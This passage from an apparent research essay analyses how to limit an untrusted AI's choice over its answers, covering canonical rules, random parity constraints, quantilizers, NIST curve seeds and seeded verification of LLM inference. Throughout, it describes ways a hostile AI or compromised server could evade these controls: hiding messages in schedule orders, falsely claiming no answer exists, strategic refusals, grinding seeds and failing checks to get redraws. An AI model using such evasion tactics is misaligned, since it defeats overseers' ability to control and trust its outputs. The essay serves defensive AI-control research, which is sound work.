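In their more realistic example, a login system has an operation that lists the accounts. The specification requires every account to appear exactly once but doesn't fix the order. A malicious developer makes the program compare the administrator's password with a number the developer controls. The list comes out in ascending order if the password is smaller and in descending order otherwise. Each call can halve the range of possible passwords, so forty calls are enough to find one password among a trillion.

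A specification that required ascending order would close this channel by making the list canonical, but Jaeger and Hardin call this approach impractical. Most of the specification languages they consider can't express the requirement that a specification leave no freedom, and no program can decide for every specification whether it leaves any. Freedom can also return later, when a programmer decides how to represent the data. Even if the output is fixed, the program's other behaviour can vary. In one of their examples, the program returns a fixed list but waits longer when the password is large.

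An alternative is to let the output vary but restrict what it may depend on. In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider an operating system in which programs send each other messages through queues. In the specification, a message sent to a full queue disappears. One implementation also tells the sender that the queue is full. The receiver can then signal to the sender by filling or emptying the queue, even if the security policy allows information to flow only from sender to receiver. Ordinary refinement proofs accept this implementation. Sun and colleagues' method rejects it, because every program step that reveals something must correspond to a step in the specification that the policy treats in the same way. With this method, they found that two hidden channels already known in a standard for single-core operating systems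 also exist in the multicore version.

This kind of proof is about the program that produces the outputs, so it suits AI-written code better than the AI itself. Nobody can currently prove such things about a large language model. When the model produces an answer directly, such as a schedule, people can only restrict the answer.

### One permitted schedule

In the ten-job workshop, requiring alphabetical order makes the schedule A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J every morning. The AI can no longer put C first or use the order of the jobs to signal anything about C's finances. But a simple program could produce this schedule, so the workshop no longer needs the AI.

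The customers may not like it either. Job A goes first every day, compared with about one day in five under a random choice, and job E always goes fifth. Whoever assigns the letters now decides who gets served early, and customers who know the rule will want to be assigned A.

Starting the alphabet at a different letter each morning, and returning to A after J, looks fairer but doesn't treat the customers equally. On the morning that starts at B, job B can't go first because A has to run before it, so C goes first. C also goes first on the morning that starts at C. Over 250 mornings, C goes first 50 times instead of the 25 expected from random choice. That is as often as an AI with one bit a day could put C first. Nobody intended this, but an AI that favoured C could have proposed the same rule and appeared to be acting in good faith.

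Still, letting an AI choose a rule once is much less dangerous than letting it choose a schedule every day. If it picks one of 1,000 rules, it has about 10 bits of influence in total instead of 20.8 bits each morning. A rule fixed in advance also can't depend on facts the AI learns later. The rule can give a customer a lasting advantage, but people have plenty of time to check for that before they adopt it, for example by working out a year of schedules.

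A canonical answer can also be bad. Christiano warned that a generic solution might be harmful, but the first or shortest solution isn't generic. A rule that picks the shortest program that passes the functional tests would tend to pick programs without security checks, because those checks usually add code. People would then get insecure code more reliably than from an AI that chose carelessly. Similarly, the shortest proofs are likely to be hard to read because explanations add length.

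People can include quality in the rule, for example by asking for the schedule with the lowest total cost and breaking ties alphabetically. That preserves some of the AI's usefulness, but the AI then has to prove that no cheaper schedule exists. This is easy for linear programs, but for NP-complete problems such proofs can't always be short unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The rule also leaves out anything that people can't include in the cost.

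Even when the rule is good and the proof is short, the AI can still refuse to give the canonical schedule. Choosing whether to refuse gives it up to one bit each morning. Dismissing it after the first refusal would cut the total to just under 8 bits a year, but the workshop might then dismiss an honest AI that failed on a hard morning. A trusted program that can supply the canonical schedule would make refusals harmless, but a workshop with such a program wouldn't need the AI. Without one, a single refusal leaves the machine idle, which the competitor across the street can see.

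## Can random constraints leave only one acceptable answer?

A fixed rule can favour someone, such as the customer whose job has the letter A. Random conditions, redrawn for each question, can narrow the accepted set without favouring anyone. Each condition is a yes-or-no test that about half of all possible answers pass, so k conditions leave about N/2^k of the N accepted answers. With k close to log2 N, about one answer is left, and the AI can only deliver that answer or nothing. Valiant and Vazirani's *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (1986) introduced this idea to study whether search problems get easier when they have just one solution.

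### Conditions made from coin flips

In the ten-job workshop, once a program has sorted the identical jobs, the time slots of A to E determine the whole schedule. If we number the slots from 0 to 9 and write the slot number of each of these five jobs as four binary digits, the schedule becomes a string of 20 bits. A coin flip for each bit decides whether that bit counts, and one more flip decides whether the number of ones among the counted bits must be odd or even. This requirement is called a parity condition.

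The last flip gives every schedule an even chance of passing. Any two schedules also pass or fail independently of each other. They differ in at least one bit, and a coin flip decides whether that bit counts. Counting it changes the total for only one of them, so if we learn that one schedule passed, the other's chance of passing is still one half.

A completely random test would have the same property, but it would need a table with an entry for every possible string. Filling that table for 14 conditions on 20 bits takes 14.7 million coin flips, while choosing 14 parity conditions takes 294.

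Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 18*, gives a short proof that this independence between pairs is enough. A given schedule survives k conditions with probability 2^−k, and it survives together with one particular other schedule with probability 2^−2k. The chance that it survives alone is therefore at least 2^−k − (N − 1) × 2^−2k. Adding this up over all N schedules gives the chance that exactly one survives:

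P(exactly one) ≥ N × (2^−k − (N − 1) × 2^−2k).

With 15,120 classes of schedules and 15 conditions, this is 25%. Bun shows that it is at least 1/8 whenever N is between 2^(k−2) and 2^(k−1).

People who don't know N can search for a suitable k. They put 20 random conditions in a fixed order and ask for an answer that meets the first ten. If one exists, they try the first fifteen; if not, they try the first five. Extra conditions can only remove answers, so each question halves the range of k left to search, and five questions are enough.

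The same search also gives an estimate of N. If the first eight conditions leave 61 schedules, N is probably near 61 × 2^8 = 15,616. The estimate is more reliable if the search stops with a few dozen answers left rather than one or two. The counting program ApproxMC repeats this with new conditions and takes the median estimate. Soos, Gocht and Meel improved the program in *Tinted, Detached, and Lazy CNF-XOR solving and its Applications to Counting and Sampling*. ApproxMC's estimates differed from exact counts by 4% on average and 33% at worst.

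### Twelve, fourteen or seventeen conditions

The table shows how different numbers of conditions affect the workshop's 15,120 classes. It assumes that the AI truthfully reports when no schedule is left, and that the workshop then draws a completely new set of conditions. It also assumes that each class survives independently of the others, which is only approximately true.

| Conditions | Average number left | None left | Exactly one left | Bits left to the AI | Mornings on which C can go first |
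| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15,120 | 0% | 0% | 13.9 | 100% |
| 12 | 3.7 | 2% | 9% | 1.9 | 32% |
| 14 | 0.9 | 40% | 37% | 0.6 | 15% |
| 17 | 0.1 | 89% | 10% | 0.08 | 11% |

The bits in the table limit the most the AI can multiply any outcome's probability, as well as the average. With 14 conditions, a particular schedule survives in one draw out of 16,384, and 60% of draws leave at least one schedule. Among those draws, an AI that delivers its favourite schedule whenever it can will deliver it about once in 9,900, instead of once in 15,120. It can therefore make no outcome more than 1.5 times as likely, which is a limit of log2 1.5, or about 0.6 bits.

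Adding conditions brings C's share down towards the fair 10%, but the workshop has to redraw them more often. With 14 conditions it needs 1.7 draws per morning on average, and with 17 it needs about nine. With 12 it rarely has to redraw, but the AI usually has several schedules to choose from.

Even 0.6 bits can be too many if a single fact is important enough. With 14 conditions, the AI can still choose on about 23% of mornings whether C runs before D. A competitor who knew the conditions could tell which mornings these were, and would learn about C's finances within about a week.

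### When the AI says that nothing is left

The AI can invalidate these figures by lying about whether any schedule is left. With 14 conditions, a schedule with C first survives in about 9% of draws. If the AI claims that nothing is left on all the other draws, and the workshop keeps drawing until the AI offers a schedule, C goes first every morning, at an average of 11 draws per morning. The AI is then vetoing random draws, and the workshop can limit its influence as with any veto, by capping the number of draws.

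This workshop can also catch the lie by having a trusted program test all 15,120 classes against the conditions, which takes almost no time. Even without such a program, the workshop knows that an honest AI finds nothing in 40% of draws, so it would report finding nothing ten times in a row with a probability of only about 1 in 10,000. An AI that made 33 false reports over a year might seem unlucky rather than dishonest, but C would gain only about five mornings. This statistical check works because the workshop knows N. If it had to rely on the AI to find the right k, the AI could claim that no schedule meets even one condition and get its full choice back.

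The AI must not influence the conditions either. Even if it controlled only the last coin flip of each condition, which decides between odd and even, it could set those 14 flips to let through any schedule it liked, whichever bits the conditions count. The workshop therefore needs trusted randomness, and it should fix the list of jobs and the way of writing schedules as bits before it flips the coins. Reusing yesterday's conditions would turn them into a fixed rule, which can give lasting advantages.

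### A trillion-bit proof in 80 questions

The faster version of Christiano's scheme in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* uses this method. Finding a trillion-bit proof one bit at a time would take about two trillion questions. Christiano estimated that random constraints would reduce this to about 80.

A binary search over a trillion possible lengths takes about 40 questions, since 2^40 is roughly a trillion. There are at most 2^n proofs of length n, so the right number of constraints is also at most a trillion, and finding it takes another 40 or so questions. The filter outputs only yes or no until the last round, when it releases a whole proof, which is safe only if only one proof meets every constraint.

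Christiano explained in the comments that the owner now gets a uniformly random proof instead of the alphabetically first one, apart from a negligible chance of error. This removes the advantage that a fixed rule gives to some answers, but a genie can still falsely answer "no". A genie that denies having a short proof pushes the owner towards longer ones, and a genie that denies meeting the constraints leaves a later genie with more proofs to choose from. As in the slower version, only the threat of destruction discourages these lies.

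The count of 80 questions also doesn't reflect how hard each one is to answer. To answer one, the genie might have to find a proof that satisfies billions of arbitrary conditions, each involving about half of the proof's trillion bits.

### When the answer needs thousands of conditions

*Unexploitable search* rejects random constraints for this reason. Pfau and colleagues describe the standard approach as adding conditions until the average reward drops, which measures how many ways there are to earn the best reward. The right number of conditions, k, differs between questions, and they expect it to be in the thousands or higher for some practical tasks. For example, a model might try to hide vulnerabilities across hundreds of lines of code by varying the spaces, comments and variable names. They say no efficient algorithm can carry out the strategy when k is that large.

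Trial and error fails because a draft written without regard to the k conditions meets all of them with probability 2^−k. An AI working this way would need, on average, about 16,000 drafts to meet 14 conditions, about a trillion to meet 40, and a 302-digit number of drafts to meet 1,000.

But a large k isn't always hard. Suppose a program has 3,000 places where either a space or a tab would do. Each parity condition is then a linear equation in 3,000 unknowns. *Extending Clause Learning SAT Solvers with Complete Parity Reasoning* (2012) notes that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for simultaneous equations, can solve a set of parity conditions in polynomial time. So an AI could write whatever program it liked and then choose the spaces and tabs to meet nearly 3,000 conditions.

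In that case, the AI can easily meet the conditions by varying trivial choices, so they don't limit the choices that matter. The workshop has the same problem if it doesn't sort the identical jobs first. Fourteen conditions then leave about 111 of the 1.8 million schedules, and about 11 of those have C in front, so the AI can put C first almost every morning. People should normalize answers before they add random conditions. For code, a trusted formatter could remove most of the variation in Pfau and colleagues' example.

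The objection is much stronger for the choices that remain, such as how a program stores its data or checks its users. These choices affect one another through the specification, so an AI can't adjust one without considering the rest. Valiant and Vazirani's result implies that having only one solution doesn't make it easy to find in general. If there were a fast method for solving formulas with exactly one solution, people could add random conditions to any solvable formula until one solution was left, then find it quickly. That would give a fast randomized method for every problem in NP.

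Calabro, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2003) describe two conflicting intuitions about how the number of solutions affects a search. A single solution may be hard to find, but a search can also get stuck between several equally attractive ones. The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and ordinary tasks may be easier. Still, Pfau and colleagues seem right about large programs and research advice. Nobody can write "good advice" as a formula, so only trial and error is left, and a thousand drafts per answer would be enough for only about ten conditions.

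### How far current samplers scale

The method is practical when the accepted set is small, as in the workshop, or when people can write the task as a logical formula that a SAT solver (a program that looks for values that make a formula true) handles well. Circuit tests, software configurations and many scheduling problems fit this description. Programs called hashing-based samplers add parity conditions until few enough solutions remain to list, then pick one from the full list at random, so they don't need to narrow the set to exactly one solution.

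Early versions could handle only a few tens of variables. *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (2014) notes that solving gets much harder when each parity condition involves more variables. Its sampler, UniGen, therefore applies the conditions only to a smaller set of variables that people specify. Ideally, these determine all the others, as the slots of A to E determine a schedule. *Constrained Sampling and Counting* (2015) reported near-uniform sampling for industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

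A formula's size is a poor guide to its difficulty, though. Soos and colleagues tested the later UniGen3 on 1,896 formulas, and it finished 1,063 of them within 5,000 seconds each. It drew 500 samples from a formula with almost 396,000 variables in about 15 minutes, but needed 82 minutes for one with 200 variables.

The guarantee in these tests was also loose. It allowed any solution to come up as much as 17 times as often as it should (4.1 bits), which in theory would be enough to put C first every morning. UniGen3 did far better when measured. Over four million samples from a formula with 16,384 solutions, it was statistically indistinguishable from a perfectly uniform sampler.

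Some faster samplers give up the guarantee. In *Testing Uniform Random Samplers*, Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025) ran five statistical tests for uniformity on seven samplers, and only UniGen3 passed them all. The main test set included only formulas from which UniGen3 could draw 1,000 samples in ten minutes with 400 megabytes of memory, so the result is weak evidence about harder formulas. CMSGen, a much faster sampler, failed every test. SPUR failed four of the five despite a proof that its method is uniform, possibly because of a bug in the program.

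*SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman, October 2026) presents a sampler that runs on graphics processors and is 83 to 1,571 times as fast as CMSGen, but does not guarantee uniformity. According to Nadel and colleagues, a guarantee still requires many solver calls with random parity conditions, an exact count of the solutions, or a computationally demanding conversion of the formula. A statistical test is a poor substitute for a guarantee when the sampler may be hostile, because the sampler could sample uniformly only during the test.

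### Proving that nothing is left

For tasks within reach of a SAT solver, people can demand proof that no answer survives the random constraints. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system for ApproxMC. A trusted source supplies random bits, and both the untrusted counting program and a verified checker use them to build the same parity conditions. The program lists the solutions that meet these conditions. The checker excludes the listed solutions and calls a separate solver, which must prove that no others meet the conditions. A verified proof checker confirms that proof, so nobody has to trust the solver either.

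If the workshop accepted an answer of "none" only with the same kind of proof, its AI could not hide a surviving schedule, and the workshop could search for k without trusting the AI.

The proofs take substantial computing time but are often practical. The program produced certificates for 1,202 of 1,896 formulas, and the checker fully verified 1,018 of them under the same time and memory limits. On average, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting. A newer counting method handled 1,787 of the formulas, but Tan and colleagues had not yet extended their certificates to it. Their work also uncovered several bugs, including one that slightly biased ApproxMC's random bits. That bias was accidental, but a hostile program could introduce a similar one deliberately, which is a good reason to take the random bits from elsewhere.

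For a hard theorem or a large program, such a proof may be too long to write down or too hard to find. People then have to deter a false "none". They can cap the number of draws and fall back on an answer that the AI didn't choose, if they have one that is good enough.

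## Does drawing the answer at random take the choice away?

The ten-job workshop can draw its schedule at random. Each morning the foreman shuffles ten cards marked A to J and reads off an order, swapping A and B if B comes first. Every accepted order can come from exactly two shuffles, so all 1,814,400 are equally likely, which makes this a uniform draw over the accepted set. If the randomness is trusted, meaning that the AI can neither choose nor influence the shuffle, the AI cannot affect the result, and the schedule carries zero bits about anything it knows. The competitor across the street sees C run before D on about half of mornings, whether or not C is in financial trouble.

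With a fair draw, each harm still happens at its base rate, which is the share of accepted answers that cause it. C still goes first on 10% of mornings, about 25 times a year, and an order that does serious damage for reasons nobody has noticed has one chance in 1.8 million of being drawn each morning. These rates are reassuring only when harmful answers are rare. If most accepted answers do harm, as with Christiano's cancer cures that also wipe out humanity, most draws will too.

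The base rate also depends on what counts as one answer. Suppose 100 programs pass a test. Two are secure and differ from each other, and the other 98 are the same insecure program with different variable names. A random draw from the 100 texts gives an insecure program 98% of the time. If the variable names are normalized first, only three distinct programs remain, and a draw from those gives the insecure one a third of the time. In the workshop, sorting the identical jobs doesn't change the odds because every class has exactly 120 members.

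Even after normalization, a uniform draw can be a poor way to choose a program. Adding useless instructions to a program doesn't make it fail its tests, so far more long programs pass than short ones. A draw from all the passing programs below a length limit would almost always give one that is close to the limit and full of pointless code.

The bigger problem is how to make the draw at all. Half of all shuffles of the ten jobs pass the check, so people can reshuffle until one does, but a random string of symbols is almost never a proof. If a solver can search the set of accepted answers, adding random constraints allows a nearly uniform draw from it. For a hard theorem or a large program, only the AI may be able to find any answers, so people may be tempted to let it supply the candidates and do only the drawing themselves.

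### Candidates from the AI

Suppose the workshop asks its AI for five schedules and rolls a die to pick one. If all five put C first, C goes first whatever the die shows. Asking for five different schedules doesn't help, because 181,440 accepted orders start with C. The AI could submit 100,000 different schedules that all start with C.

The draw barely affects hidden messages either. The AI and its recipient can agree in advance to divide the accepted orders into 362,880 groups of five, with one message per group. The AI then submits all five orders from the group that stands for its message. The recipient can identify the group from whichever one is drawn, so the draw reduces the capacity only from 20.8 bits to 18.5.

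A list limits the AI only if it covers much of the accepted set. A list of 907,200 different schedules, half the set, would let C go first on at most 181,440/907,200 = 20% of mornings. In general, if the list covers a fraction q of the set, any outcome is at most 1/q times as likely in a draw from the list as in a draw from the whole set. A computer could easily check such a list of schedules, but nobody can list half of all the proofs of a theorem.

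### Drawing from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) gives the same 1/q limit without a list from the AI. Taylor was concerned about an AI that maximizes an imperfect score. Out of billions of possible answers, the one with the highest score may rank first because of a flaw in the scoring.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution over answers. It ranks the answers by score and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability. It then draws one of these at random, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth of the distribution, measured by probability.

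The limit on harm follows from the 2^b bound. The kept answers had a total probability of q under the trusted distribution and now have a total probability of 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely, and the probability of every other answer drops to zero. If the cut-off falls within an answer, that answer keeps only part of its original probability, so its factor is less than 1/q. The bound therefore applies with b = log2(1/q), and the average of any measure of harm that is never negative can rise to at most 1/q times its average under the trusted distribution.

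The proof doesn't depend on the score, so the limit holds even if a hostile AI does the ranking, as long as people supply the distribution and make the draw.

Taylor also showed that no other method with the same limit on harm has a higher average score. The limit means that no answer can be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. A quantilizer gets the highest average score possible within this limit by raising answers to their maximum probability in order of score, starting with the highest, until the probabilities add up to 1.

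In the workshop, the trusted distribution gives every accepted order the same chance, and the AI ranks the orders. The table shows the most the AI can achieve.

| Fraction kept | Bits | Mornings on which C can go first | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0 | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Best half | 1.0 | 20% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Best quarter | 2.0 | 40% | 1 in 250,000 |
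| Best tenth | 3.3 | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Best thousandth | 10.0 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Like the two-bit budget, a quantilizer protects well against rare accidents and poorly against common outcomes such as C going first.

The foreman can draw 100 schedules at random, have the AI rank them, and pick one at random from its top ten, so nobody has to sort all 1.8 million. The limit still holds, because the top ten can't cost more in total than all 100, so their average cost is at most ten times the average for the 100. An AI that favours C would get it to go first on about 88% of mornings. If the foreman instead drew ten schedules at random and let the AI pick one, the same limit would apply, but C would go first on only 65% of mornings.

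As before, the factors multiply over several mornings. With q = 1/2, the chance that C goes first five mornings in a row can rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 3,125.

The main difficulty is finding a trusted distribution that produces good answers often enough. Suppose a weak but trusted model writes an excellent program once in a billion attempts. To get that program reliably, people would have to set q to about a billionth, and the guarantee would then allow any harm to be up to about a billion times as likely as under the trusted model. The guarantee therefore protects people less as they rely more on the AI to pick out rare answers.

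### Where the curve seeds came from

All these draws need random numbers that nobody has biased, and it can be very hard to show afterwards that a number was random. Cryptographers had this problem for 25 years with numbers that protect much of the internet.

An elliptic curve is, roughly, the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Many signatures and secure connections use one of a few standard curves. In 2000 the US standards institute NIST adopted several curves for digital signatures and published each with a number called a seed. A hash of the seed determines the coefficient b. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation.

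The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda notes that the curves were supposed to be "verifiably at random". Anyone can hash a seed and confirm that it leads to the published curve. Since the hash's output is unpredictable, nobody can pick a curve and work back to its seed.

But someone can try one seed after another and keep the one whose curve they prefer. A 20-byte seed has 2^160 possible values, and every seed that led to a sound curve would have passed the check. After a million tries, they can expect to find a curve with any given property that one curve in a million has. This gives them about 20 bits of choice and takes only computing time. People therefore suspected that the NSA knew of a secret weakness in some curves and had searched for seeds that led to one.

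The suspicion had some basis, because a choice of constants can hide a trapdoor. Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST also standardized, uses two fixed points on a curve. Whoever creates the points can know a secret number that links them. With that number and a short stretch of the generator's output, they can predict all later output. The points look the same whether or not anyone knows the number.

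### Rules that leave room for choice

*How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), by Daniel Bernstein and colleagues, examines how much choice such rules leave. They model the public as a test that accepts or rejects a curve along with its supporting data, such as a seed. Jerry, their name for the authority that issues the standard, can pick any curve and data that pass.

"How to Manipulate Curve Standards" showed that whoever chooses the seed can still steer the result, by producing elliptic curves from hashed seeds whose coefficients begin with the hexadecimal digits BADA55. Six hexadecimal digits are 24 bits, so the search takes about 17 million hashes, plus the work of checking that the curve is sound.

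A stricter rule, meant to leave no choice, takes the seed from a famous constant such as π, which nobody could have rigged. But someone still decides which constant to use, which hash function to apply, and how to turn the digits into bits. Even ten options for each give 1,000 curves, or about 10 bits of choice, and the chosen combination can look natural. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that plausible versions of the criteria behind the Brainpool curves, which use such constants, would let an attacker target a weakness found in one curve in a million, or about 20 bits of choice. For a set of criteria from Microsoft, the figure was one in a hundred thousand, or about 17 bits.

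CryptoExperts' *Million Dollar Curve* takes its randomness from the February 2016 draws of many national lotteries, so that nobody, including the designers, could put a trap in the curve. Lotteries are a good source because the results are public and no single person controls them all. The designers still have to fix the list of lotteries and the procedure before the draws. If they could see the results of 15 lotteries and then drop one or none, they would have 16 curves to choose from, which is 4 bits of choice.

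### A generator started from the clock

The best available account of the NIST seeds came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee who remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" but had forgotten the exact words. Solinas died in 2023, and Valsorda offered a bounty that year for the original wording.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that a Claude model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not to a joke. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how the model compared the published seeds with 34 combinations of typical generators from the 1990s. In several seeds, certain bits were always zero, which pointed to one generator. The model then reconstructed that generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting values, which were ten timestamps between May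 1997 and April 1998.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed the result by rewriting the program. The program feeds the current time in seconds to the generator, takes 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed and rejects candidates that don't give a valid curve. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was candidate number 1,842 in a run that started on August 16, 1997.

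This leaves far less choice than a free pick from 2^160 seeds. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, which is 26 bits. Valsorda adds a generous 4 bits for a free choice among the first 16 suitable candidates after each start, bringing the total to about 30. The new finding rules out a method that Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017, which used 70 bits of freedom to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves.

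Valsorda concludes that 30 bits would not have been enough to target a small class of weak curves or to plant a back door. That seems right for very rare weaknesses. But 30 bits are enough to find a curve with a property that only one in a billion has, so they are more than enough for the one-in-a-million weakness that Bernstein and colleagues considered. A clock isn't a trusted source of randomness either, because whoever runs the program can choose when to start it or set the clock to any date.

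The case against deliberate selection therefore also needs other evidence. Valsorda cites Koblitz and Menezes, who argued in 2015 that the NSA is unlikely to have known a weakness that everyone else had missed for 15 years. By now, everyone else would have missed it for more than 25. Testing a single curve was still advanced work in 1997, so a secret search through a billion of them also seems far-fetched.

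In the runs that Valsorda lists, 21 candidates pass all the known rules, but only ten appear in the published standards, and the difference remains unexplained. The run that produced P-256 had already reached a suitable seed at candidate 876, and P-224 came from the fourth suitable candidate in its run. A program error may have rejected good curves about half the time, or the program may have used up random numbers while testing and so skipped some candidates. A person who inspected each curve and vetoed some could have left a similar record. Infobae mentions other unexplained details, including the origin of one more seed and of the starting points that four of the curves use for calculations.

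### Fixing the order of events

The workshop would have the same trouble if it replaced the foreman's cards with a random number generator whose starting value is the second at which the AI submits the day's list of jobs. The AI could work out in advance which schedule each second would produce. C comes first for one second in ten, so a delay of about ten seconds is usually enough to get it there. Waiting for one particular order of the whole list would take 21 days on average. If the AI can submit the list at any time within an hour, it can choose among 3,600 starting values, or 11.8 bits, and nobody would find the delay suspicious.

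As with random constraints, the remedy is to settle everything else before the draw. The AI hands in the list, the workshop locks it, and the foreman shuffles the cards only after that.

If the customers don't trust the foreman either, C and D can each give him a number from 1 to 1,814,400 in a sealed envelope. The foreman opens both envelopes, adds the numbers, subtracts 1,814,400 if the total exceeds it, and uses the schedule with the resulting number. As long as one customer picks at random and neither knows the other's number, every schedule is equally likely, whatever the other customer wrote.

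Cryptographers do this over a network with digital envelopes that only the sender can open. But the customer who opens last can work out the result before opening theirs, and then claim to have lost the key. If C opens last and the workshop responds by drawing again, C can go first on 19% of mornings instead of 10%. The rule for a missing key must not give another draw to whoever claims to have lost it.

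### Checking each word against a seed

Language models already draw their answers at random, one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program uses a random number to pick one. Whoever controls the server could ignore the random number and choose plausible tokens that encode a message, and the text would still look normal.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a way to catch this. They want to stop attackers who take over a server and smuggle out the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, by hiding them in its ordinary answers. Their defence assigns each request a seed, which determines every random number used to generate the answer. A second, trusted server repeats the calculation and checks that each token is the one the seed should have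 produced.

Suppose the model gives "early" a probability of 50%, "late" 30% and "today" 20%. A simple sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 so that "early" gets 0 to 0.5, "late" gets 0.5 to 0.8 and "today" gets 0.8 to 1. If the seed produces 0.62, the token has to be "late". A server that writes "today" has broken the rule, even though "today" would have been a reasonable word.

The trusted server can check an answer by feeding the whole text through the model in one pass to get the probabilities at every position. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this is three to five times as efficient as generating text. The server can also check only a random sample of messages. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, provided the attacker can't predict which messages the server will check.

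Some earlier methods compare only traces of the model's internal calculations. According to Rinberg and colleagues, a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it afterwards and report matching traces. Those methods therefore confirm that the text fits the model's calculations, but not that the sampler picked it. With the assigned seed, a verifier can check that too.

A check can't reasonably require an exact match, because computers round numbers and a sum can depend on the order of addition. If the seed gives 0.7999 in the example, a tiny rounding difference can turn "late" into "today" without any cheating. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and arranged the answers as a branching tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had one continuation, 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. With Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, 99.8%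 had only one.

The check therefore estimates how likely each token would be under the assigned seed, given normal rounding errors. It accepts likely tokens as safe. It labels an unlikely token suspicious if it was among the model's top few choices (eight in the main results) and dangerous otherwise. To stay unnoticed, an attacker has to hide the message in the few places where more than one token is acceptable.

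### How much still gets through

Rinberg and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. With the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could send less than 0.5% of the information that unchecked text could carry, so a theft of the weights that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200 days. These figures assume that the attacker fully uses every acceptable alternative, so a real attack would probably be slower.

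The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The rate is below 10^−2 (1%) in the abstract but 10^−2% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. This rate is the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags as dangerous. An honest answer of 500 tokens would set off five false alarms on average at 1%, while at 0.01% only about one such answer in twenty would set off any. The smaller figure is probably the intended one, since the paper's graphs show the rate in percent.

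Half a percent of the full capacity is very little for stealing a terabyte, but it can be a lot for sending a short message. Rinberg and colleagues put the full capacity at about 16 bits per token, so 0.5% is about 0.08 bits per token, and a 500-token answer could carry up to 40 bits. That is twenty times Dalrymple's tentative budget of two bits a day.

Tighter limits are possible if the recipient doesn't know the seed. In the experiments, only about 2% of tokens had more than one acceptable value. If each of those tokens has two acceptable values, a 500-token answer can carry roughly 10 bits. Rinberg and colleagues warn that this estimate is simplified and that attackers may find prompts with many more such tokens. They also suggest that the server could settle close calls by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, which would remove the choice that the seed leaves open.

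All these limits depend on who picks the seed. If a dishonest server can try 1,024 seeds for each request, it can choose among up to 1,024 answers. Each is correctly generated from its seed, so the server can send up to 10 bits per request and every answer will pass. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted source for the seeds and a limit on retries. The retry limit matters because they also suggest regenerating answers that fail the check. If each retry came with a new seed, the server could fail the check on purpose to get another draw.

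### A fair draw from a slanted model

The check constrains whoever runs the server by comparing the output with the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't protect against a model whose probabilities are already slanted. Rinberg and colleagues say in a footnote that their scheme doesn't defend against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

Suppose the workshop's AI is a language model that gives a total probability of 90% to schedules that put C first. The workshop assigns a random seed each morning, the server follows it exactly, and the trusted server confirms every token. C still goes first on about 225 of 250 mornings, because the draw, though fair, is from the AI's distribution and not from the accepted set.

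Such a model can also send messages. It could put nearly all its probability on schedules with C before D when C is in trouble, and on schedules with D before C when C is fine. The seed would then have almost no effect on the order of C and D. The teacher models that preferred owls in the subliminal-learning experiments would also have passed this check, because their lists of numbers were genuine samples from those models.

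People can use a trusted copy of the model to look for a slant. Instead of waiting a year for enough schedules, the workshop could give Monday's question to the copy 1,000 times with different random seeds and count how often each customer comes first. If C came first in 900 of the 1,000 schedules, the workshop would see the slant the same day. The copy gets the same question as the original, so the model can't distinguish the test from the real request. But the workshop would still have to think of counting who goes first, and a slant towards one order out of 1.8 million could easily be too small to show up in 1,000 draws.

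## Can several models limit what any one of them chooses?

Sampling fairly from a biased model still gives biased results, but people who have several models can compare the probabilities they assign. If one model assigns a schedule a 90% probability and two others assign it only a few percent each, the first may favour it for reasons unrelated to the task. Consensus sampling, which Kalai and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in 2026, uses such differences to limit a hostile model's influence, even if nobody knows which model is hostile or what its goal is.

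The method relies on a language model's ability to calculate how likely it was to produce a given text, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens. People can't do the equivalent. As Adam Kalai pointed out in a talk, someone who is shown a drawing of a cat can't work out how likely they were to draw the same one.

### One round with three models

People first set three numbers: k, the number of models; s, the number they assume to be safe; and R, the maximum number of tries. Each try has three steps:

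1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

If no answer gets through in R tries, the method refuses.

Suppose the workshop has three models and assumes that two are safe, without knowing which two. Here are two schedules that might come up:

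| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
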